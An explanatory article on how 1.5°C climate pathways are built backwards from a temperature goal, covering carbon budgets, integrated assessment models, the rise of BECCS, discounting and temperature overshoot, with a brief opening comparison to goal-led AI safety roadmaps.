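# Net-zero and 1.5°C climate pathways as a warning for scenarios that start from a goal

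## Temperature targets, carbon budgets and the models that work back from them

A 1.5°C pathway is a modelled course of emissions, energy use and technology over several decades that ends with the world no more than 1.5°C warmer than it was in 1850–1900. Researchers fix the temperature limit first, then work out what would have to happen for the world to meet it. Governments have drawn on the results when setting net-zero dates and agreeing targets at the yearly United Nations climate talks. As emissions kept rising, the pathways came to depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air at a scale nobody has achieved, and on deploying new technology very fast. People still disagree about whether this was a fair answer to the question governments had asked or a way of making the target look reachable as it became harder to meet. The dispute also matters outside climate policy, because some roadmaps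 for artificial intelligence are built the same way and reach a safe outcome by assuming safety techniques that do not yet work reliably.

### Forecasts and goal-led scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, and events can prove it wrong. A goal-led scenario starts with a desired outcome and works back to what would have to happen to reach it, with no claim that any of it will happen.

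The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook* and insists that none of them is a forecast. *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), the IEA's guide to how it builds them, describes two as exploratory, meaning that the modellers set the starting conditions and calculate where they lead. The Current Policies Scenario starts from the energy policies firmly in place in August 2026, and the Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategies. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE Scenario), the modellers set the end point and work back from it. That end point is an energy sector with no net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, and at least an even chance that warming in 2100 is below 1.5°C.

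According to the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, the agency made this scenario because the British presidency of the 2021 climate talks wanted to know what achieving 1.5°C would mean for the energy sector. The question assumed that the target would be met, so it left no room to answer that it would not be. The IEA has since revised the path each year but kept the 2050 end point.

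This makes a goal-led scenario hard to check. If emissions in 2030 turn out far above the NZE Scenario, the IEA has made no error, since it described only what the goal would have required. A critic has to ask instead whether the world could deliver the assumed growth rates, costs and technologies. The IEA writes that it does not try to anticipate breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion, but also that the NZE Scenario needs widespread use of carbon dioxide removal technologies that are "currently unproven at large scale". The two statements are compatible because small removal plants already exist. The modellers may include a technology that works in a few places, but they have to assume that it can be built thousands of times over.

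### How 1.5°C became the target

Climate Analytics (2015), a climate research institute, traces the older goal of 2°C to the European Union in 1996, after ministers had considered the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The goal entered the Copenhagen Accord, the political deal of the 2009 climate talks. By then more than 100 vulnerable countries, led by small island states, were already calling for 1.5°C. According to the University of Leeds' *1.5C*, virtually all tropical coral reefs are at severe risk at 2°C, and stopping at 1.5°C would slow sea-level rise by roughly 30%. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries committed themselves to holding warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

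They did so before they knew what the lower number required. In the decision adopting the agreement, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), governments noted that their pledges pointed to greenhouse gas emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, and that staying below 2°C meant reducing this to 40 billion. They gave no figure for 1.5°C, leaving it "to be identified in the special report". In the same document, they invited the IPCC to write that report by 2018, on the impacts of 1.5°C and the related emission pathways. The IPCC accepted at a meeting in Nairobi in April 2016. The modellers therefore started from a given temperature limit and looked for emission pathways that would meet it.

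### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Climate scientists can turn a temperature target into a limit on emissions because the warming that carbon dioxide causes is close to proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. This is because carbon dioxide does not break down in the air the way methane does, in about a decade. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of each year's carbon dioxide emissions, but much of the rest stays for centuries, so the year in which a given tonne was emitted has little effect on the warming.

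Two further effects keep the relation near a straight line. Each added tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at its main wavelengths. But oceans and land also take up a smaller share of each added tonne, so more of it stays aloft, and the two effects roughly cancel. With emissions in gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes), the rule is:

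warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45°C × (total net emissions ÷ 1,000 Gt)

It follows that any temperature limit allows only a finite total. The part still unspent is the carbon budget: the carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given temperature. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, a yearly update that follows the IPCC's methods, set out the sum for an even chance of 1.5°C. Human activity had warmed the world by 1.24°C on average over 2016–2025. They expect other gases and particles to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide:

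(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 Gt

This amount counts from the middle of the decade, so they subtract the 213 Gt that the world emitted between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 Gt for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. Calculating with the rounded figures leaves 135 to 140 Gt, but they publish 130 Gt. A hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 Gt in this calculation, so rounding alone could explain the difference.

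The remaining carbon budget does not always shrink by the amount emitted each year. The estimate is 130 Gt, the same as a year earlier, although the world emitted about 42 Gt in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes this to a reassessment in which human-caused warming rose by less than expected. The budget also depends on the required odds of meeting the target. For an 83% chance of staying under 1.5°C, the same source gives 30 Gt, which is less than one year's emissions.

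The 0.10°C for other gases and particles depends on a less visible assumption. Forster and colleagues take that value from scenarios in which the world is already on its way to net zero carbon dioxide, with methane emissions falling by about half between 2020 and 2050 and nitrous oxide by about a fifth. Depending on how those cuts turn out, the budget could be about 200 Gt larger or smaller, which is more than the entire budget. The number that modellers use as a physical limit is therefore partly based on scenarios that start from a goal.

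The latest published budget is slightly larger. In the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the November announcement of an international team that adds up the world's emissions every year, 150 Gt remain for 1.5°C, and total emissions in 2026 come to 43.3 Gt:

150 Gt ÷ 43.3 Gt a year ≈ 3.5 years

At 42 Gt a year, the estimated 130 Gt would last just over three years. Higher temperature limits allow much more time. The team's previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026), reported budgets of 170 Gt for 1.5°C, 525 Gt for 1.7°C and 1,055 Gt for 2°C, each giving even odds of staying within the limit. The 2°C budget was about six times the 1.5°C budget.

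### Net zero, carbon removal and overshoot

Because the rule concerns net emissions, there are two ways to respect a budget: emit less, or take some of the gas back.

Carbon removal, called "negative emissions" in older texts, means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it durably. Planting forests is the familiar method. Direct air capture is a newer one, in which machines take carbon dioxide from the air and operators store it underground. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) catches the gas at a power station or factory and puts it underground. On a coal plant, this avoids an emission but does not remove carbon dioxide already in the air. Bioenergy with CCS (BECCS) does remove carbon, at least in principle, because plants draw it from the air as they grow, and an operator burns or processes them for energy and stores the carbon dioxide released.

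Net zero means that removals balance the remaining emissions. Reaching net zero for carbon dioxide alone roughly stops the warming that this gas causes. Net zero for all greenhouse gases is stricter, because removals must also make up for the methane and nitrous oxide that farming will go on producing. The 2050 date in the NZE Scenario refers to carbon dioxide from the energy sector.

Overshoot means exceeding a temperature limit for a time and returning below it later. The IPCC's 2018 report allows for this in its definition of a 1.5°C pathway. In the opening chapter, *Framing and Context*, Allen, Dube and colleagues (2018) included any pathway that gives a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of either staying below 1.5°C or returning there by around 2100. They wrote that the world can keep to the carbon budget by reaching net zero before using it up, or by removing more CO2 than it emits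 after exceeding it. They also warned that the impacts of these two courses differ greatly. A world that spends decades at 1.7°C and returns below 1.5°C by around 2100 still meets the definition, whatever damage its reefs suffer in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how much now depends on the second course. Suppose total carbon dioxide emissions fall in a straight line from 43.3 Gt in 2026 to zero in 2050. The world would emit about 500 Gt in that time, some 350 Gt more than the budget. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, the excess adds about 0.16°C, for a peak near 1.66°C. The IEA's scenario peaks just below 1.7°C. Returning to 1.5°C by removal alone would mean taking those 350 Gt back out of the air, which is equal to about eight years of present emissions. Cuts in methane could reduce the amount of removal needed. But Forster and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes removing a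 tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it, and that in some model studies this symmetry weakens as the excess grows.

### What an integrated assessment model does

The budget gives a total and is silent on who should cut what, and when. For that, researchers turn to integrated assessment models, computer models that join energy, land, economy and climate. The modeller supplies population and economic growth for each region, the present and expected future costs of each technology, the supply of fuels and land, and a limit on carbon. In a typical set-up the program then searches for the mix of technologies that meets demand for energy and food at the lowest total cost without breaking the limit:

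minimise the sum over all years of: cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

subject to: the sum over all years of (emissions − removals) ≤ carbon budget

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the model reduces the weight of future costs. The second line contains no dates, so a tonne removed in 2080 fully offsets a tonne emitted in 2030 unless the modeller adds a separate cap on peak warming.

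The model produces a pathway that specifies how much coal, solar power, forest or BECCS each region has in each decade, along with the resulting emissions, the total cost, and the carbon price that would bring about that mix. If no combination satisfies the limit, the run fails, which means the target is out of reach under those inputs. Some models solve for the whole century at once, as if future costs were known perfectly, while others solve for a few years at a time.

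The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) describes the agency's model as a simulation framework "with elements of optimisation". It covers the energy system in 29 regions. Its inputs are much the same as those of least-cost models (population, economic growth, prices, policies, technology costs), but it does not simply find the lowest-cost pathway over the century. A finding about least-cost models therefore need not hold for the NZE Scenario, or vice versa.

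### Warming and emissions in late 2026

Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. They expect it to pass 1.5°C around 2030. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* notes that 2024 was the first year above 1.5°C. The IPCC measures warming as a 30-year average so that one hot year does not determine whether the target has been missed.

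Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projection that fossil emissions fell by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 Gt, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Most of the projected dip comes from oil, after war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz restricted supply. Total carbon dioxide emissions still rose from 42.8 Gt to a record 43.3 Gt. The whole increase came from land use, mainly peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño. The longer trend is more encouraging. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, against 1.7% in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, which slows the growth but has not yet produced a lasting decline.

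Evans (2026), writing in *IEA* about the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, reported that the world remains on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. None of the scenarios now stays under 1.5°C throughout. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) puts the lowest peak in the updated set at around 1.7°C, at even odds, and all the pathways that return to 1.5°C by 2100 rely on substantial carbon removal. The Global Carbon Project calculates that the removal now in operation, excluding forests and other conventional methods, offsets less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions a year.

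## How carbon removal entered the models

BECCS grew out of research on Swedish paper mills. In 2000 Kenneth Möllersten, a doctoral student in Stockholm, was studying how the mills could profit from carbon trading. Pulp mills burn wood residues for energy, so a mill that buried its carbon dioxide would have negative emissions, which it could perhaps sell. According to Carbon Brief's *Timeline*, which draws on interviews with the people involved, Möllersten presented this idea at a conference in Cambridge in April 2001. In the audience was Michael Obersteiner of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an Austrian institute that builds global energy models. A few weeks later the two discussed the idea by phone, and they wrote a paper in two weeks.

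David Keith and James Rhodes, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, were working on the same combination around the same time. In an article that April, Keith wrote that modest use of biomass could benefit people and the environment, but he already doubted that energy crops grown on a large scale would.

### A reserve in case of bad news

Möllersten and Obersteiner's paper became *Managing Climate Risks*, a short letter by Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues that *Science* published on 26 October 2001. The group argued that the world would need ways to remove greenhouse gases from the air quickly, especially if climate change caused unforeseen catastrophic damage. They estimated that BECCS could cut emissions over the century by more than 500 Gt of carbon. That is over 1,800 Gt of carbon dioxide, or about 42 years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

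Obersteiner later told Carbon Brief that governments should have planned to meet an ambitious target without BECCS, and prepared BECCS in case of bad news about the climate system, such as signs of abrupt change. Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues described this as a "real option" in a longer report, *Biomass Energy, Carbon Removal and Permanent Sequestration* (2002). The buyer of an option pays a small sum now for the right to act later, if acting proves worthwhile. Here the early investment would be research and, in some places, land set aside for growing biomass.

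They also warned that removal is slow. Even at 5 Gt of carbon a year (about 18 Gt of carbon dioxide), reversing the emissions of 1850–2000 would take 70 years, assuming all other emissions had stopped. They thought it "naïve" to keep using fossil fuels until climate change became real and then switch on a "carbon scrubber".

BECCS was meant to make stricter targets possible as well as to serve as insurance. The air held roughly 371 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in 2001, and the lowest level in most policy discussions was 450 ppm. Obersteiner recalled being "very annoyed" that people accepted this figure simply because the models could not go below it. The first of two advantages the 2002 report lists for BECCS is that it allows stricter targets than many people thought possible. The report also recommends that modellers add the technology to their models, and includes a scenario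 by Christian Azar and Kristian Lindgren that reaches 350 ppm, with global emissions below zero from about 2070. That scenario uses BECCS because the target requires it, not because the climate changes in an unexpected way. *October 26, 2001* (2023), from All Our Yesterdays, quotes a retrospective in which the originators called these early scenarios "the cradle" of the ones now underpinning the Paris Agreement.

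### Lower concentrations and the choice of RCP2.6

Modelling teams took up bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) around 2005, Detlef van Vuuren of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency told Carbon Brief. Until then, the lowest scenarios held carbon dioxide at 450 ppm, which researchers assumed would keep warming to 2°C. New work on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases suggested that 450 ppm gave at best an even chance of meeting that goal, so emissions would have to be lower than researchers had thought.

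Azar's team in Gothenburg, with Möllersten as a co-author, was among the first to calculate how much BECCS could save. In 2006 they used a global energy model to compare the cost of meeting two targets with and without carbon capture. For 450 ppm, capture at fossil-fuel plants lowered the cost by 35%, and adding BECCS raised the saving only to 37%. For the stricter 350 ppm target, the saving was 45% without BECCS and 75% with it, so BECCS more than halved the remaining cost.

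In 2010 Azar, Obersteiner and others used three global energy models to test whether the world could bring atmospheric carbon dioxide below its level at the time. They found that this required a broad mix of energy technologies, and that BECCS significantly improved the prospects of reaching about 350 ppm. In *The optimal portfolio of emissions abatement and low carbon R&D*, Lemoine (2010) concluded from both studies that BECCS is more valuable for ambitious targets than for weaker ones.

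Carbon removal became standard in the models as a result of an IPCC expert meeting in Noordwijkerhout, the Netherlands, in 2007. Climate scientists wanted a few common emission pathways, from very low to very high, to run through their climate models. Researchers label such pathways by radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and particles trap, in watts per square metre. The two lowest candidates came from van Vuuren's team and its model, IMAGE. One reached 2.9 watts without negative emissions, and the other 2.6 watts with them. Participants could not decide between them and provisionally kept both. After other teams reproduced the 2.6-watt result, the organisers chose that pathway, which became RCP2.6 (for "representative concentration pathway").

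The IMAGE team could run their model with or without BECCS, but the 2.6-watt target depended on it. In RCP2.6, carbon dioxide emissions fall to about −1 Gt of carbon a year by 2100. Solar and wind power grow only a little, partly because the model's cost figures favoured carbon capture. In the real world, solar and wind are already slowing the growth of emissions, while BECCS hardly exists so far.

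According to Van Vuuren, most other teams then tried to reproduce the 2.6-watt pathway, and added negative emissions to their own models to do so. The agreement between models that later reports could cite therefore came partly from many teams adding the same technology to reach the same number.

### Why runs failed without removals

Whether a least-cost run fails depends largely on how fast emissions can fall and how low they can go. Van Vuuren, Deetman and colleagues (2013) explained both constraints in *The role of negative CO2 emissions for reaching 2 °C*.

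The speed of emissions cuts is limited because a fossil-fuel power station lasts around 40 years and replacing it early is expensive. Even in ambitious scenarios, emissions hardly ever fell by 4% of their 2000 level every year for a decade. If the economy grows by 2% a year, such a fall requires cutting emissions per unit of output by 6% a year, and the world had managed about 2%, for short periods. The lowest level emissions can reach also matters, because aviation, freight and farming will probably go on emitting something.

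For a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 2°C, they allowed 1,600 Gt of carbon dioxide emissions between 2000 and 2100, less than a third of what the world would emit without climate policy. They then calculated how far below the no-policy level emissions had to be by 2020. If emissions could fall by 2.5% a year and reach zero, the required reduction was 10%. If 5 Gt a year could not be eliminated, it was 25%. If emissions could go down to −6 or −10 Gt a year, it was 0 to 10%, and with cuts of 4% a year, no reduction was needed by 2020.

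A simplified case shows where the extra time comes from. Suppose the world emits 40 Gt a year in 2020, can cut by at most 1 Gt each year, and has a budget of 800 Gt for the rest of the century. If emissions cannot go below zero, the cuts must start at once:

40 years of decline × an average of 20 Gt = 800 Gt

Starting even a year later would exceed the budget, and the run would fail. Now let emissions continue down to −10 Gt a year and stay there until 2100. The world can wait seven years and still end up with the same total:

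(7 × 40) + 800 − 50 − (23 × 10) = 800 Gt

The sum consists of seven more years at full emissions, the decline to zero, another ten years of falling to −10 Gt, and 23 years of steady removal. Because real emissions kept rising, the remaining carbon budget was smaller each time modellers updated their starting year, while the assumed maximum rate of emissions cuts did not change. More runs therefore failed to stay within the budget, until bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) allowed modelled emissions to fall below zero.

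Modellers could have assumed faster emissions cuts or lower energy demand instead of adding BECCS. The RCP2.6 team remarked that most low scenarios relied on alternative technologies and considered lifestyle changes only indirectly. Some runs could have met their target without BECCS, but at a higher cost, as Azar's cost comparison for 350 ppm shows. Those runs used BECCS because it was cheaper. Discounting contributed to this by making removals late in the century look cheap today.

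Carbon removal also brought temperature overshoot into the models. In 2013 Azar's team found that BECCS made otherwise unreachable temperature targets achievable if the world could temporarily exceed them. When they ruled out overshoot, the cost saving from BECCS nearly disappeared.

### Why BECCS and not another method

An energy model has to meet demand for electricity and fuel in every period. BECCS helps meet that demand while removing carbon, so part of its cost counts as the cost of energy. Biomass can also provide power, heat, hydrogen or liquid fuel. Direct air capture uses energy without supplying any. Van Vuuren and colleagues set it aside as relatively expensive, and ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients so that plankton take up more carbon) as a serious environmental risk. They considered new forests an attractive option, but a forest takes up less carbon as it matures, and fire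 can release the carbon it has stored.

BECCS was also easy to add, because many models already had bioenergy and carbon capture as separate technologies. The calculation in the 2002 report was simple. Obersteiner and colleagues took four existing IIASA scenarios without climate policy and looked up the amount of biomass burned or processed in each. They assumed that operators could capture 90% of the carbon at power stations and hydrogen plants and 50% at ethanol plants. This gave a total of 240 to 450 Gt of captured carbon over the century, or roughly 880 to 1,650 Gt of carbon dioxide.

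The result is only as reliable as the biomass figures behind it. In the wider set of scenarios that includes these four, world bioenergy use grows from 46 exajoules a year to between 150 and 470 by 2100. Using the removal estimate meant accepting that three- to tenfold growth. In a rougher estimate in the same report, Azar and Lindgren assumed 400 exajoules but noted that half that amount, which also halved the removal, was more plausible given social and environmental limits.

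According to Chatham House (2020), a London policy institute, BECCS also became almost the default because its effect on emissions at a given carbon price is fairly simple to quantify compared with that of newer methods. This made it convenient for modellers, but does not show that anyone could build it at the scale assumed in the models.

### The Fifth Assessment Report

In its Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, the IPCC mentioned BECCS as a possible option and cautioned that detailed analysis was scarce. By the Fifth, in 2014, most scenarios that met the 2°C goal included it. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) reported that 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with staying below 2°C (87%) had net negative emissions worldwide in the second half of the century, compared with 235 of 653 scenarios with weaker targets (36%). One would expect this difference if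 tight carbon budgets were driving the use of removals.

The 101 scenarios are not quite the same as "scenarios that depend on BECCS", though they are often used as a stand-in for them. New forests also contribute to net removal, and a scenario can use a great deal of BECCS without going below zero. Of the 581 scenarios across all targets that got more than 5% of their primary energy from BECCS, 252 still had positive net emissions in 2100.

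A count of scenarios also doesn't prove that removals were necessary, since a least-cost model will include them whenever they are cheaper. Better evidence comes from runs in which modellers restricted the technology. Fuss and colleagues report that pathways without negative emissions all cost substantially more. In a passage that Chatham House quotes, the IPCC concluded that many models found no pathway likely to stay under 2°C when little bioenergy, CCS or BECCS was available. That finding doesn't cover every model, and it depends on the models' assumptions about demand and their limits on the speed of change.

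In the 2°C scenarios, BECCS removes 2 to 10 Gt of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 and, by Chatham House's figures, an average of 12.1 Gt a year by 2100. For comparison, the oceans were then taking up about 9 Gt a year. Over the century, some scenarios removed 1,000 Gt or more, which nearly doubled the 1,200 Gt that Fuss and colleagues gave as the remaining budget for 2°C. In the same report, the IPCC acknowledged that nobody had yet built and tested such a plant at scale. Fuss and colleagues expected that some removal would be necessary to stabilise the climate and did not want modellers to drop BECCS, but they asked for research into land, storage, costs and public acceptance before governments came to rely on it.

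### What the originators say now

Obersteiner told Carbon Brief that others had "unfortunately misused" BECCS by putting it into ordinary scenarios when its purpose was risk management. Most of the models cannot represent that purpose because they calculate a single future with known costs and a known climate response. Nothing in such a run can turn out worse than expected, so there is no reason to keep a technology in reserve. BECCS enters the plan only if it lowers the total cost.

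Both originators were blunter in Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025). They said they had meant removals to cancel past emissions, in addition to cuts to fossil fuels, and had stressed that future removals were no excuse for delay. Obersteiner, now at Oxford, said that they might go to heaven for trying to solve the climate problem, but that "we should go to hell, because we created overshoot". Möllersten found the outcome "quite disheartening". Keith has also lost enthusiasm for the idea, and in an expert survey that Skeptical Science reposted, he was sceptical of using BECCS "beyond narrow niches".

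The 2002 report shows that the warnings were there from the start. But "misused" somewhat understates the originators' role. They had asked modellers to include BECCS, published a 350 ppm scenario built on it, and later co-wrote some of the studies showing how much it lowered the cost of strict targets. BECCS may also have worked poorly as insurance. Azar's team calculated in 2013 that it could lower temperatures by only about 0.6°C per century, which is too slow for an emergency.

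Van Vuuren, whose team produced RCP2.6, described a choice for governments. They could follow the scenarios with BECCS and risk permanently higher concentrations if the technology never arrived, or they could cut emissions even faster in the short term, when those scenarios were already ambitious. Van Vuuren called this "by far the most important question" and hoped science could help decision-makers with it.

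## Why least-cost models put off cuts and remove carbon later

In most pathways, a cost calculation determined the balance between faster emissions cuts now and more carbon removal later, and the result depended heavily on how much the modellers discounted future costs. Few governments ever openly chose between the two.

Least-cost models divide a cost incurred t years from now by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) reports that the detailed models that produce emission pathways typically use a rate of 5 to 6% a year.

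Suppose an operator can remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 for $200. Seen from 2026, 54 years earlier, that costs:

at 5%: 200 ÷ 1.05^54 ≈ $14

at 2%: 200 ÷ 1.02^54 ≈ $69

Suppose also that a factory could avoid emitting a tonne today for $50. Avoiding that tonne and removing one in 2080 count equally towards a carbon budget for the whole century. At a 5% discount rate, the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it in 2080, but at 2% it is cheaper to cut now. The two options cost the same at about 2.6%. At 5%, removal in 2080 could cost almost $700 a tonne and still look cheaper than the $50 cut.

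The tonne warms the planet for 54 years, but most of these runs count only the cost of cutting and removing emissions, not the climate damage. The calculation also assumes that the $200 removal plant will exist.

### Why emissions don't stop at zero

Economists treat a carbon budget much like an oil field, as a finite stock to use up over time. In the cheapest plan, the last tonne avoided must cost the same in every year after discounting. Otherwise, moving a cut from an expensive year to a cheaper one would lower the total. The carbon price that brings about this plan therefore rises at the discount rate, a result known as the Hotelling rule:

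price in year t = starting price × e^(rt)

Emmerling and colleagues built a small model on this rule. As the price rises, emissions fall, and they reach zero when the price equals the cost of eliminating the last remaining tonne:

years until net zero = (1 ÷ r) × ln(cost of the last tonne ÷ starting price)

But the price keeps rising until 2100. Removal methods that were too expensive at net zero become worthwhile, so emissions fall below zero. Since the total for the century is fixed, each tonne removed late allows an extra tonne to be emitted earlier. For tight budgets in this small model, raising the discount rate by one percentage point increased the overshoot by up to half.

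Emmerling and colleagues, who include van Vuuren, then repeated the test in WITCH, a full integrated assessment model that has supplied many scenarios to the IPCC. They combined eight discount rates (1 to 8%), seven carbon budgets (400 to 1,600 Gt for 2011–2100) and three assumptions about removal technology: none, BECCS only, or BECCS with direct air capture. That made 168 runs, of which four had no solution. They measured overshoot as total net-negative emissions over the century, divided by the carbon budget. For a budget of 1,000 Gt with both technologies available, they found:

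| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The lower rate reduces net removal by about 300 Gt, or seven years of present emissions. It also delays net zero, because early cuts leave more of the carbon budget for later.

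The carbon prices for 2100 help explain the difference in removal. Direct air capture in WITCH starts at roughly $275 a tonne before energy costs and becomes cheaper over time. A carbon price of $1,093 is about four times that starting cost, while $289 is barely above it.

Discounting matters much less when there is little carbon removal to postpone. Across all the runs, raising the discount rate by one percentage point increased overshoot by 1.6 percentage points with neither technology, 5.7 with BECCS alone and 11.7 with both.

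The 46% figure is probably high for a typical model. In a public database of runs from five models, overshoot averaged about 14% for budgets near 1,000 Gt. But it averaged 91% for budgets near 400 Gt, so the world would emit nearly twice the budget and later remove the excess.

### Other assumptions that favour BECCS

How much BECCS a model run uses also depends on which other removal methods the model includes. Until about 2019, most models included only BECCS and new forests, and the potential for new forests is limited. When modellers added direct air capture, BECCS use fell by 20 to 37%, but total net removal increased, making the pathways more dependent on removal.

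Assumptions about the rest of the energy system can also change how much carbon removal a model uses. Modellers usually cap the share of wind and solar power to keep the simulated grid stable, and models with tighter caps build more BECCS power stations. One team assumed much more efficient buildings, vehicles and appliances, and met the 1.5°C limit without any carbon capture or BECCS. Another added new technologies in industry, freight and aviation, which reduced the need for removal by up to 18%.

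The models also leave out some costs of BECCS. The price of biomass affects how much BECCS is used more than the cost of the power plants does, yet many models may not fully count the diesel, fertiliser and irrigation needed to grow energy crops. In one comparison, crop and forest residues supplied half the biomass in 2050 on average, at almost no cost in the models. Few models include the cost of checking across borders that the carbon stays underground.

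*From Zero to Hero* (2019), a review of carbon removal in the models behind the IPCC's 2018 report, found that most 1.5°C runs minimized the cost of meeting a target in 2100 without realistic limits on how fast removal could grow. Runs with such limits, or with other goals such as protecting food supply, generally used much less removal and cut emissions faster in the near term. The review also describes the danger of planning on removal that never happens. A comparison of two models found that failing to build direct air capture at the planned speed could leave the world 0.8°C above its target in 2100.

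### A limit that applies only in 2100

A high discount rate makes late removal attractive, but a pathway can exceed a temperature limit only if the modeller allows it. Most modellers did, because they had set the limit for 2100 alone. They did this partly because researchers had defined RCP2.6 and its companion pathways by the extra heat trapped at the end of the century. Other teams limited total emissions over the whole century, which also lets the world emit too much at first and remove the excess later.

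In 2019, Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues reported in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* that nearly all such scenarios allowed weaker near-term cuts and higher mid-century warming. They noted the odd implication that the best way to keep to a temperature limit is to exceed it first.

In *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the carbon removal comes from the form of the target. They used GET-Climate, which describes energy technologies in detail, and a revised version of DICE, a model of economic growth and climate without separate technologies. They first ran each model with a limit on trapped heat from 2100 onwards and noted the temperature it reached around that year. Then they ran it again with that temperature as a ceiling for the whole period. Both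 runs ended at about the same warming, but only the first could exceed it earlier.

Net-negative emissions were small under the ceiling, where they mostly offset gases other than carbon dioxide, and large under the 2100 limit. The difference grew as the target became stricter. Much of the net-negative emissions in published pathways therefore comes from the choice to model a 2100 limit when a ceiling was also possible.

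A ceiling doesn't eliminate carbon removal, however. In one of the two models, total carbon dioxide removal was almost the same under both kinds of target. Under the ceiling, it offset continuing emissions from activities such as aviation and farming, which kept net emissions near zero. Changing the target therefore answers critics who object to overshoot, but not those who doubt that anyone can build BECCS at scale.

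### The removal bill for overshoot

The relation between emissions and warming gives a rough price for returning from an overshoot. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, lowering the temperature by 0.2°C takes:

0.2 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 440 Gt of net removal

That is just over ten years of present emissions. Removing it at 10 Gt a year would take 44 years. These are net figures, so operators would also have to offset any remaining emissions. If those were 5 Gt a year, operators would need to remove 15 Gt a year, or about 660 Gt in total.

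At $200 a tonne, the 440 Gt alone would cost $88 trillion. If the whole cost fell in 2080, people living then would have to pay the full amount, but a model would count it as about $6 trillion at a 5% discount rate or $30 trillion at 2%.

The amount of carbon dioxide that would have to be removed later is also uncertain, as Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*. They took a pathway that reaches net zero carbon dioxide in 2060. On a middle estimate, its warming peaks close to 1.5°C, so it should need no net removal. They ran the pathway through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with a different plausible response to emissions, and calculated how much removal would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. In a quarter of the versions, it took 400 Gt or more.

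Most of that removal would make up for a higher peak than expected. In some versions the planet also kept warming after net zero, and stopping that warming alone could require removing up to 200 Gt. The IPCC's labels for overshoot pathways don't reflect this range because they use only the middle estimate of warming, with "limited" overshoot meaning up to about 0.1°C and "high" overshoot up to 0.3°C.

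Schleussner and colleagues therefore want the world to prepare several hundred gigatonnes of removal capacity in case the climate responds strongly to emissions. This is close to the insurance that Obersteiner and Möllersten had in mind in 2001. Land, storage and construction speed limit how much capacity anyone can build, so a pathway that already uses most of it for a planned overshoot leaves little to deal with a strong climate response.

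### Damage that cooling doesn't undo

Some of the damage remains even if the temperature comes down. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea-level rise by 2300, on top of roughly 80 cm without overshoot. In a bad case, the total could be about three times the central estimate. Thawing permafrost and warming peatland would also release greenhouse gases, adding only about 0.02°C of warming by 2300 for each century of overshoot. Both estimates come from pathways with similar rates of cooling, and larger overshoots could behave differently.

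Local climates may not return to their earlier state either. In two detailed climate models, regional temperatures around the North Atlantic differed for a century or more between a world that had overshot and one that had stabilised without overshooting. The size of the effect differed between the models, so they are a poor guide to what a particular country should expect.

In *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways*, Meyer, Bentley and colleagues (2022) examined the exposure of more than 30,000 species to dangerous temperatures in a scenario that exceeds 2°C and then cools. They found that exposure rises suddenly but falls only gradually. Later cooling also cannot reverse deaths from heatwaves during the overshoot, and poorer countries may never recover the economic growth they miss.

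A slow decline of 0.03–0.04°C a decade would still avoid about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with holding the temperature at its peak. But a town planning flood defences or hospitals today would usually have to look 50 years or more ahead for a later decline to change its decision. With a shorter horizon, it has to prepare for the peak, so two pathways that both end at 1.5°C can require very different preparations.

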